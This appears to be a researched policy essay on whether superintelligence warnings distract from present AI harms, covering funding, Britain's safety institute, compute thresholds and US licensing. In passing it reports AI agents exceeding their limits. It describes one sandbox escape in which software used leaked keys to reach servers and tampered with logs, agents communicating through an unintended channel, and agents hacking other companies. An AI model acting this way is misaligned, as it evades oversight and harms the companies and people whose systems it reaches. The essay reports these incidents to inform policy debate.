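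Opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers seldom focused on long-term AI risks. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched these newspapers' opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. They classed 11 as long-term, meaning the main argument concerned hypothetical or existential risks, and 31 as short-term, meaning it concerned concrete problems in the near future. Risk was not central in the other 32. Short-term pieces increased the most after ChatGPT was released.

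Politicians wrote none of the pieces about long-term risk. Three of their pieces were about short-term risk, and most of the others did not focus on risk. Politicians may have neglected biased policing software, but fear of superintelligence is unlikely to be the reason.

The long-term pieces came from a handful of people, mainly academics in fields such as mathematics, economics and philosophy. The four by mathematicians all had the same author. No computer scientist wrote one, although computer scientists wrote more pieces overall than any other academic group. A few prolific writers can therefore make a concern look widespread, or make it seem to disappear by not writing about it.

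The classification also needed judgement. Bruinsma and colleagues divided the pieces among three readers, one per piece, so nobody knows how often the readers would have disagreed. Opinion pages are an imperfect guide to political attention, since a minister can work on an AI law for a year without writing a column about it.

### Interpreting the stories

Other scholars study what stories about AI mean and whose interests they serve. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) analysed statements by leaders of the AGI industry and called them "deep hype", meaning promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Such promises are nearly impossible to check, so investment can continue for longer than it would under ordinary hype, which fades when something promised soon doesn't arrive. Companies can also sustain the hype by revising what they mean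 by AGI, whereas a product with one clear purpose, such as insulin, visibly works or fails.

This usefully explains how a promise can survive disappointment, and it gives officials a reason to ask companies for dates and tests. It fits some of the industry's claims better than others, since companies have also made predictions about benchmarks, revenue and mathematical problems, many of which have already proved right or wrong. Belsunces Gonçalves ties AGI to people who think regulation is obsolete. That describes some investors well, but many people who expect superintelligence want much stricter laws, and some want superintelligence banned.

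In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three camps by closely reading one text from each. They chose *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to represent people worried about extinction, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen to represent those who want faster progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to represent critics of present harms. They conclude that all three stories treat the future of AI as largely fixed and so narrow the choices that governments consider.

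The passages they quote complicate that conclusion. *The Problem* calls for an international halt, which would make no sense if superintelligence were inevitable, and DAIR says that people can refuse harmful systems. Close reading can identify what a text assumes and which remedies it leaves out, but one text per camp isn't enough to establish what most people in that camp believe. Showing that a minister dropped a policy because of a manifesto would require evidence from outside the texts.

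Interviews have a similar limit. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in 2020, who thought the most common stories about AI were polarised and distracted the public from what the technology could really do. Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied scholars' beliefs about these stories and not the stories themselves, so the interviews don't show that anybody was distracted.

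*Method, Mind, and Morality* combines both approaches on a much larger scale, with about 371,000 newspaper articles, 1.4 million Twitter posts and 57 interviews with people who work in AI. Interviewees who discussed moral questions tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, seldom both. The study did not measure how any framing affected AI's development, but it includes Sam Altman's statement that Eliezer Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, a warning helped create one of the companies that Yudkowsky now wants to stop. But this is one founder's recollection, and OpenAI had other founders and motives.

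### Money

AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated decisions, argues in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that talk of superintelligence diverts money as well as attention. The group cites $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research, and an international project, backed by the British and Canadian safety institutes, to make future systems follow human goals. It also objects to justifying such grants by multiplying a small chance of extinction by an enormous loss.

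A funder who reasoned that way would give nothing to present harms, but few institutions seem to do so consistently, and a government with voters to answer to is unlikely to. The argument is more plausible inside a fixed budget, where funding one project can mean not funding another. Loi and colleagues suggest that research on chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions loses out when long-term risks take a large part of the money for alignment.

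An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. Such access is worth watching because legislators seem to listen to their own staff more than to lobbyists. But the placement doesn't show what the fellow advised, or that Heinrich would have had different priorities without the fellow.

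Grants to groups working on present harms did not collapse when extinction became a public topic in 2023. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of three such groups, the Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and DAIR. They gave the three a total of about $3.1 million in 2021 and $3.3 million in 2023. US prices rose about 12% in between, so the real value fell slightly. But the two largest grants of 2023 came in August, well after the extinction statement. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work focused on present harms, without saying how long they would take to spend it.

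The $336 million covers one very large funder's grants over an unstated period, while the $3.3 million covers three small groups in a single year, so the figures don't show that safety research gets a hundred times as much. The gap may still be large. But Open Philanthropy grew out of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good, and its other causes include global health. If it had never worried about AI, it might have spent the money on malaria nets rather than on groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League.

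In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help the regulators that enforce the rules on privacy, broadcasting and finance build up their expertise in AI. These two sums are a poor measure of whether the government cares more about future systems than present ones, because the regulators already had staff and budgets, while the taskforce started from nothing. For a fair comparison, we would need to know how much each regulator spends on AI in total, and whether the Treasury would have given them more if the taskforce had not existed.

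### Would present harms have had more attention?

To show from any of this evidence that warnings about superintelligence distract from present harms, a critic has to estimate how much attention those harms would have received without the warnings. A rise in attention to superintelligence or to present harms doesn't provide that estimate.

A simple statistical model of Google searches since January 2022 suggests that interest in existential risk drew attention away from copyright. In the model, when interest in existential risk is one standard deviation higher, interest in copyright is about 0.3 standard deviations lower, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Searches about copyright still rose sharply after warnings of extinction spread in spring 2023, but if the model is right, they would have risen more without the warnings. In the same model, interest in existential risk has a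 small positive effect on searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and no clear effect on most of the other topics.

The model assumes that nothing else affected interest in both subjects, which is surely false. A lawsuit by authors against an AI company, for example, could prompt searches for copyright in the same week that interest in extinction fell. The estimates address the right question but are too fragile to settle the argument.

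An event with a fixed programme gives clearer evidence of a trade-off. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers had said at the outset that existing international efforts and national governments were best placed to deal with harms in those areas. This division of work is reasonable if those bodies do their part, and critics can fairly check whether they did.

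Reports by legislative committees could provide a longer record, since they list the risks lawmakers considered before making recommendations. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks named in reports by US state AI committees with a catalogue drawn from academic research. Repeating the comparison each year would show whether committees stop listing bias or surveillance as they start to list superintelligence, and whether this happens more in states where lawmakers heard the warnings about it.

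When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments, Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic, said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had stopped believing it more than a year earlier. He thought that distraction had occurred neither in individual opinion nor among the coalitions that lobby governments. Since Biden's 2023 executive order, he said, people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate. But he was describing a period when few legislators had thought much about extinction. Many more became alarmed in September 2026, so the hearings and bills that follow will be a harder test of his conclusion.

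## Safety institutes and compute thresholds

Attention to superintelligence affects policy when a government sets up an institution or passes a law. The Obama White House considered superintelligence in 2016 and set it aside. Britain created an institute in 2023 to test the most capable models, and American and European lawmakers wrote rules for models trained with very large amounts of computation. Official documents record the stated reasons for these decisions, which are not always the real ones.

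### Leaving superintelligence aside in 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) set out the Obama administration's approach to AI after five public workshops and a consultation that drew 161 responses. The report described the idea of an intelligence explosion, including a version that ends in human extinction, but concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

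The 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems, and fund research on longer-term problems. Nine years later, the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams reached a similar conclusion about many measures.

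The council's forecast was weaker than its argument. In its covering letter, the council called broad, human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years, or before 2036. That is hard to reconcile with a survey it cited, in which half the researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. The council also cited a review which found that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, which should have made officials less sure of their own.

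Leaving superintelligence aside gave officials room for practical work. They recommended sharing safety data on self-driving vehicles, modernising air traffic control and developing rules for drones. The council also asked a committee of federal agencies to watch for milestones that might show AGI was approaching. One was a single method that could do jobs that had previously needed several. Another was a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then learn to write poetry in Russian much more quickly. Large language models have since more or less passed both milestones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) drew attention to both these monitoring plans and the judgement about superintelligence.

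The council recommended that industry keep the government informed, but it proposed no way to make companies disclose that AI had passed a milestone, and it did not say what the government should do when that happened. It had noticed that monitoring would become harder if competition made laboratories secretive, as Anthropic's redactions later showed. A duty to report would have imposed little burden in 2016 and been useful under either forecast, so the council's own argument supported going further. Donald Trump took office three months later, and nobody knows what Obama's officials would have done with more time.

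Concern about superintelligence had very little influence on federal policy between 2016 and 2022, yet Congress passed no general law on data privacy or biased automated decisions in those years. If that concern were the main obstacle to such laws, they should have been easier to pass then. The comparison is loose, because AI as a whole also got much less attention at the time.

### Britain builds an institute

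Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. He said that in the most extreme and unlikely case, people could lose control of AI through superintelligence, although nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He also warned of terrorism, cyberattacks and fraud. He said Britain would build the capacity to test models rather than rush to regulate, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand. Superintelligence was therefore one of several reasons for the institute, and not the most immediate.

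At the summit, leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release, but no law required it. Computer Weekly later reported that MPs were concerned the institute had been unable to get early access to some models.

At a UK parliamentary committee hearing, a minister said that so much work had gone into the summit and the institute that much of the government's dialogue was necessarily about safety. The minister wished the government had talked as much about innovation, though critics of superintelligence framing usually think the framing neglects other things.

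A House of Lords committee shared the critics' worry. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. It still wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. So a person can reject the superintelligence framing and still want the institute to have more power than Sunak gave it.

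The Labour government elected in 2024 seemed to agree. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the government's promise to consult shortly on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models and to put the institute on a statutory footing. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. In *AI Security Institute*, the minister, Clark (2025), answered that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

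By then the government had renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It announced in February 2025 that the institute would concentrate on serious security risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That was a loss for people who wanted the institute to examine biased software. But it also took on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, and the government justified the change on grounds of national security rather than superintelligence.

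### Did testing replace legislation?

Geoff Mulgan, who once ran policy in Downing Street for Tony Blair, thinks safety institutes helped companies avoid regulation. *The AI distraction machine* (Mulgan, 2026) describes seven moves that he believes technology companies use. The first is to support interesting work that has little effect, such as university ethics centres or tests of model safety, nearly always as an alternative to legislation. Bletchley is one of his main examples. He calls the institute's testing important but says it covers a tiny fraction of AI's risks and has had little real-world effect.

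Mulgan is largely right that testing took the place of legislation in Britain. Sunak presented testing as a substitute, and Labour did not deliver the rules it promised. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The institute depends on voluntary cooperation, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, learning of an incident, or getting its way when it disagrees with a company about safety. The MPs listed ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to halt a release.

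It is less clear that the institute caused the delay. Sunak's stated reason for waiting was a lack of knowledge, and an institute is a sensible way to gain it. That excuse became weaker as the institute learned more, but ministers found others. On 23 September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote to the committee's chair that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At that autumn's Labour conference he sounded much less open to regulation.

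*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan told the conference Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build one and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in the article thought he was overstating the law. A developer who copies unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban on training. A shortage of British data centres also does not protect British people from models trained in America. None of these arguments depends on the institute.

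Mulgan's claim of little impact is harder to judge. In April 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models and suggested safety improvements to the companies. Mulgan objects that the first warnings about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came from Amazon. But in a May debate recorded by Westminster Brief, the government said that the institute had worked with Anthropic on Mythos before its deployment. Both accounts could be true, because an institute that relies on a company's goodwill may find a problem and report it only to the company. If the fixes stay private, outsiders can't check the minister's claims or Mulgan's.

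The institute has published useful measurements. In tests published in May 2026, it measured how long a hacking task the leading models could reliably finish. That length had been doubling every five months from late 2024 onwards, and the newest models were well above the trend. Ministers also had expert help when AI agents exceeded their limits that summer. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that such incidents had occurred at OpenAI, at Anthropic and at the institute itself, which stopped the activity and published an investigation.

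Narayan also said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents, which is embarrassing for an institute whose job is to understand these risks. That assessment supports the view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that ordinary precautions can provide much of the control that AI needs.

### Burnham's proposals

The institute's clearest effect on policy came at the end of November 2026, when it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current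 safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November. According to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he credited Sunak with creating a "global asset". Mulgan had written in August that bodies like this had little real-world impact. Three months later, one of them helped to change a prime minister's position, although that change has not yet become a rule.

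Burnham proposed four international "guardrails", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

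Britain will seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

He spoke of recursive self-improvement rather than superintelligence, but the fear is nearly the same. Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he told MPs that his intervention came partly from such conversations. Critics of the framing worry about this kind of access, but in this case it led to a call for disclosure and outside checks, which most of them also want. Domestic events mattered too. Britain's cybersecurity agency received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and officials suspected that AI was used in a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

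The plan's weakness is that it does not yet require AI companies to do anything. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated law. It has a reason to wait, since American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models, but a country can set conditions for selling a product within its borders wherever the product was made. A pending cybersecurity bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, which is useful to hospitals and water companies but is not the incident reporting by AI developers that the MPs asked for. If Britain waits years for the compact, Mulgan's complaint will apply to it too.

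Parliament could strengthen the safety institute without making it a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that regulatory powers would threaten the safety institute's standing as a trusted technical body. It recommends a narrow bill on frontier AI that leaves thresholds, tests and rules on access to model weights or systems to specialist authorities, which can change them as the technology develops.

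Britain has not done much more about present harms. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator and a new law covering the whole life of an AI system (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Discrimination and data protection law already apply to AI, but the committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), has separate sections on the difficulty of tracing what caused a harm and on the lack of an effective remedy. Parliament has acted on some specific abuses. The Online Safety Act became law on the day of Sunak's speech. A 2025 data law made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent, but it also loosened the limits on fully automated decisions about people.

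British ministers avoided broad legislation on both frontier models and present harms. A reluctance to burden a promising industry explains this better than the hypothesis that superintelligence distracted them from present harms. If it had, one would expect strict rules for frontier models and neglect of everything else.

### How a compute threshold works

Any law on "the most capable models" has to say which models those are. Several legislatures have answered with a compute threshold, which applies when the arithmetic operations used to train a model exceed a fixed number. A common estimate for language models is

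training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just over the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but about an eighth of the 10^26 used in American measures.

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, so a university or start-up is unlikely to perform that many by accident.

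Computation is attractive as a threshold mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Computation is also more precise than "AI", a term that Parson considered too weakly defined to regulate well. But a threshold only determines who has to do something. It can trigger a one-page notification or a demanding safety audit, and the harm from setting it badly depends on which of these it triggers.

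### What the number misses

Training compute is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained on biological data might be more useful to someone designing a virus than a much larger chatbot. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a method called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that required 10^26 operations when the law passed would need only 10^25 about three years and four months later, and the law would no longer cover it, even though it was meant to. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more companies exceed the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable and that the law was meant to spare.

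Computation after training is another problem for compute thresholds. A company can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies at once. In one of the incidents Narayan described, hundreds of agents communicated through an unintended channel over several days. The amount of computation used to train a model doesn't indicate how many copies a company will run or what it will connect them to.

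These faults matter less if regulators use the threshold as a first filter to choose which models to inspect. Inspectors still need tests like the British institute's to determine whether a model is dangerous. The faults are more serious if lawmakers treat every model below the threshold as safe. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, he argued that the bill could create a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

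### Five measures and where they stand

| Measure | Threshold | What it required of developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
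| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and over $100 million in training costs | Safety plan, means of shutdown, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26, with most duties limited to developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish safety plans, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26, with a similar revenue test after amendments | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

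The European threshold is the most flexible. A model above it is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and the developer can contest that presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and change the threshold without new legislation. California's SB 53 counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and it requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. These provisions follow Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to correct.

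Superintelligence framing had some influence on all five measures. The Biden order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could evade human control through deception. The preamble to the EU act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored SB 1047. But the same texts name chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, so someone who thought superintelligence impossible could have supported all five because of terrorism alone.

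SB 1047 was also a test of whether AI companies use talk of catastrophe to obtain rules that suit them. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement and asked Congress for licensing, opposed the bill and said regulation should be federal. That fits Mulgan's accusation that technology leaders call for regulation in public and resist it in practice. But the industry did not follow a single strategy. Anthropic obtained amendments, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and endorsed SB 53 a year later.

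There is little evidence yet of how much good the thresholds have done. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules under the Biden order but had not finished them when Trump revoked the order. This suggests that a president can remove a duty as quickly as a predecessor imposed it, and that laws last longer. The laws are too new for anyone to know whether incident reports lead to safer models. Because they mainly require disclosure and testing, they would do limited harm if superintelligence never came.

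The governments that adopted thresholds also legislated on present harms. In 2025, within weeks of signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law requiring safeguards for companion chatbots, although he vetoed a bill to limit automated decisions by employers. New York has its own law on companion chatbots. Congress has passed no compute threshold, but in 2025 it made publishing intimate deepfakes without consent a federal crime.

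The EU AI Act provides both the strongest evidence against the distraction hypothesis and the best evidence for it. Most of the act concerns current uses of AI. It bans practices such as social scoring and regulates software used in hiring, education and policing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which negotiators added later, largely in response to ChatGPT. Yet the duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations have applied since August 2025, while most people affected by hiring or policing software must wait until at least December 2027 for the high-risk rules, which were proposed first. Late technical standards and pressure to ease the burden on business explain the postponement better than fear of superintelligence does, but it still leaves job applicants rejected by faulty software in 2026 without the protection of those rules.

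## The AI race, licensing and proposed bans

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence. The next day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban it. Trump's administration had come to office promising to leave the industry alone, but it had spent part of the summer deciding who could use the most capable American models. Some of these policies would have been very different if nobody had believed that superintelligence was coming, and others would have been much the same.

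### The race to be first

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to win a race to AGI. It described AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

The case for such a programme is that the first country to reach superintelligence would stay ahead for good, which depends heavily on recursive self-improvement. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both advance at the same speed. China then reaches each level of capability six months later, and the lead never grows. Now suppose AI doubles the speed of American research and leaves Chinese research unchanged. After a year the United States has made two years of progress at the old speed and China has made one, so the lead has grown from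 six months of progress to 18. But Chinese companies could copy the methods, steal the model or use AI in their own research, which would shrink the lead.

Even if the winner of the race gained a lasting advantage, the right amount of regulation would still depend partly on the size of a country's lead. A rule that delays each new model by a month would do more harm to a country with a two-month lead than to one with a two-year lead.

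The race framing can also work without superintelligence, since people can want better AI for physics and medicine without expecting an intelligence explosion. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, declares that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" and calls AI an important frontier of scientific discovery.

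In the UN speech, Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Such a lead would leave room for some caution, but Trump promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", as Walker reports in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026). Although he treated superintelligence as a prize worth winning, he dismissed its dangers, comparing warnings that AI would kill everyone to earlier warnings about global warming (Walker, 2026).

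Trump also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI. Leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had just urged binding safety measures, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026). Yet before that week's summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two governments were discussing a channel for talking about AI. A race doesn't rule out such contacts, since each country has reasons to fear an accident in the other.

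The idea of superintelligence probably did not lead Trump to oppose regulation. He revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025, long before he started using the word. The AI race made his position easier to defend, because he could present any rule as help for China.

### Renaming AI

Trump told the UN that "all of United States documents" would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He had recently polled his social media followers about a new name, and "superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls. The rebranding looks more like marketing than a forecast. Walker links it to protests over data centres and worries about jobs, and adds that it is unclear whether Trump meant to invoke the existing concept of superintelligence.

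It is also unclear whether agencies carried out the change. Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico by executive order, but the press accounts of his UN speech describe only a spoken instruction. His exact words are uncertain too, since Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, could not find an official transcript and noted that news outlets quoted Trump differently.

If agencies did obey, the main problem would be confusion. A contract for "super intelligence" might be for software that sorts letters. American diplomats who wanted to negotiate limits on superintelligence in the usual sense would need another word for it, because their own government would already be using the term for every chatbot.

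In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026), Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, argues that such terms distort how people understand computer systems, misdirect public concern and "derail legal and policy frameworks". Sinha traces the problem to 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" for a funding proposal, largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, a rival field. The name encouraged people to measure software against human minds. Marvin Minsky, who helped write the proposal, later called "intelligence" a suitcase word because people pack so many unrelated mental processes into it.

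Sinha's best example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Reporters wrote about "rogue agency" and breakouts from sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test AI. In plainer terms, software got past the barriers around a test, used leaked passwords and keys to reach a company's servers, and tampered with the logs. An official who reads the plainer description can ask who leaked the passwords and keys and why nobody was watching the logs.

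But plain language can mislead too. Sinha describes a language model as a text-prediction engine with no concept of truth. Much the same description would have fit the models of 2022, which could not prove open conjectures or break into servers, so officials learn little from it about what a model can do. The evidence that vocabulary matters is also weak. When Hou and colleagues removed words that describe AI in human terms from reading material, most of their readers' opinions barely changed. Sinha's worry applies better to statutes, because a judge has to decide what a word covers and may send someone to prison as a result.

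### Licensing without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. It asked for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The order's stated reasons were about security. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. The order also provides for classified tests of AI models, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, reads the order as an attempt to oversee the cybersecurity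 risks of advanced models. Someone who doesn't believe in superintelligence could have written the same order after seeing how many software flaws AI was finding.

The order sets up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing models and a clearinghouse in which companies share software flaws. Companies could in theory refuse to take part. Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that the administration couldn't have used the order to require licences, because it doesn't rely on a statute that allows them and courts would quickly have blocked them.

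Ten days later the administration used a different law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented.

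Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that it did this to make sure it complied. Presumably, Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from the rest. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown that night.

The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* quotes Anthropic as saying that the letter cited "national security authorities". The officials' later explanations were about hacking. Fable was the public version of Mythos, with limits on its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon and five other companies found a way around those limits. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business'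 *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards. Lutnick's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that controlled technology will reach people who shouldn't have it. Added safeguards can reduce that risk but would do little to address a fear that the model was on the way to superintelligence, so the way the controls ended also suggests that officials were worried about hackers.

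Another possible motive is punishment, because the administration had been fighting with Anthropic over the military use of its models. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the administration also put pressure on OpenAI, which confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

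Critics from different political camps concluded that the United States now had licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases as proof that the June order had created involuntary preapproval. That overstates the order's role, since Commerce used export controls to withdraw Fable and could have done so without the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it.

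A company can't follow rules it hasn't seen. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary and after the fact, but concedes that a government should be able to block an unsafe release. According to S&P Global (2026), export-control bureau head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law didn't require them to. Those agencies might have noticed that the simplest way for Anthropic to comply was to cut off American hospitals and software companies as well, which is the loss to defenders that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

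The race argument did not prevent any of this. RANE, a risk-intelligence company, warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and give Chinese rivals a victory, which is close to what Trump says about regulation. But someone who wants to win the race can also argue for keeping the best models away from foreigners. Because the race argument can support either an open release or a shutdown, it is a poor explanation for why officials chose one or the other.

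### From a statement to a statute

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence that could end once scientists agreed it was safe and the public wanted it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make the prohibition permanent, so even if scientists and the public agreed on both points, Congress would have to repeal the law before developers could proceed.

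Sanders and Casar based their case for a ban mainly on past events. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted that AI had escaped their control and hacked other companies, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' break-in. They also quote the three companies' promises to pause or stop if their safeguards fell behind, and argue that none had taken meaningful steps to honour them. These are good reasons for outside supervision but weaker evidence that superintelligence is near, because a system can escape a badly secured test without being cleverer than the people who built it.

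The bill would ban superintelligence outright and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The bill's official summary defines advanced systems as those trained with at least 10^25 operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's text counts a system as superintelligence if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

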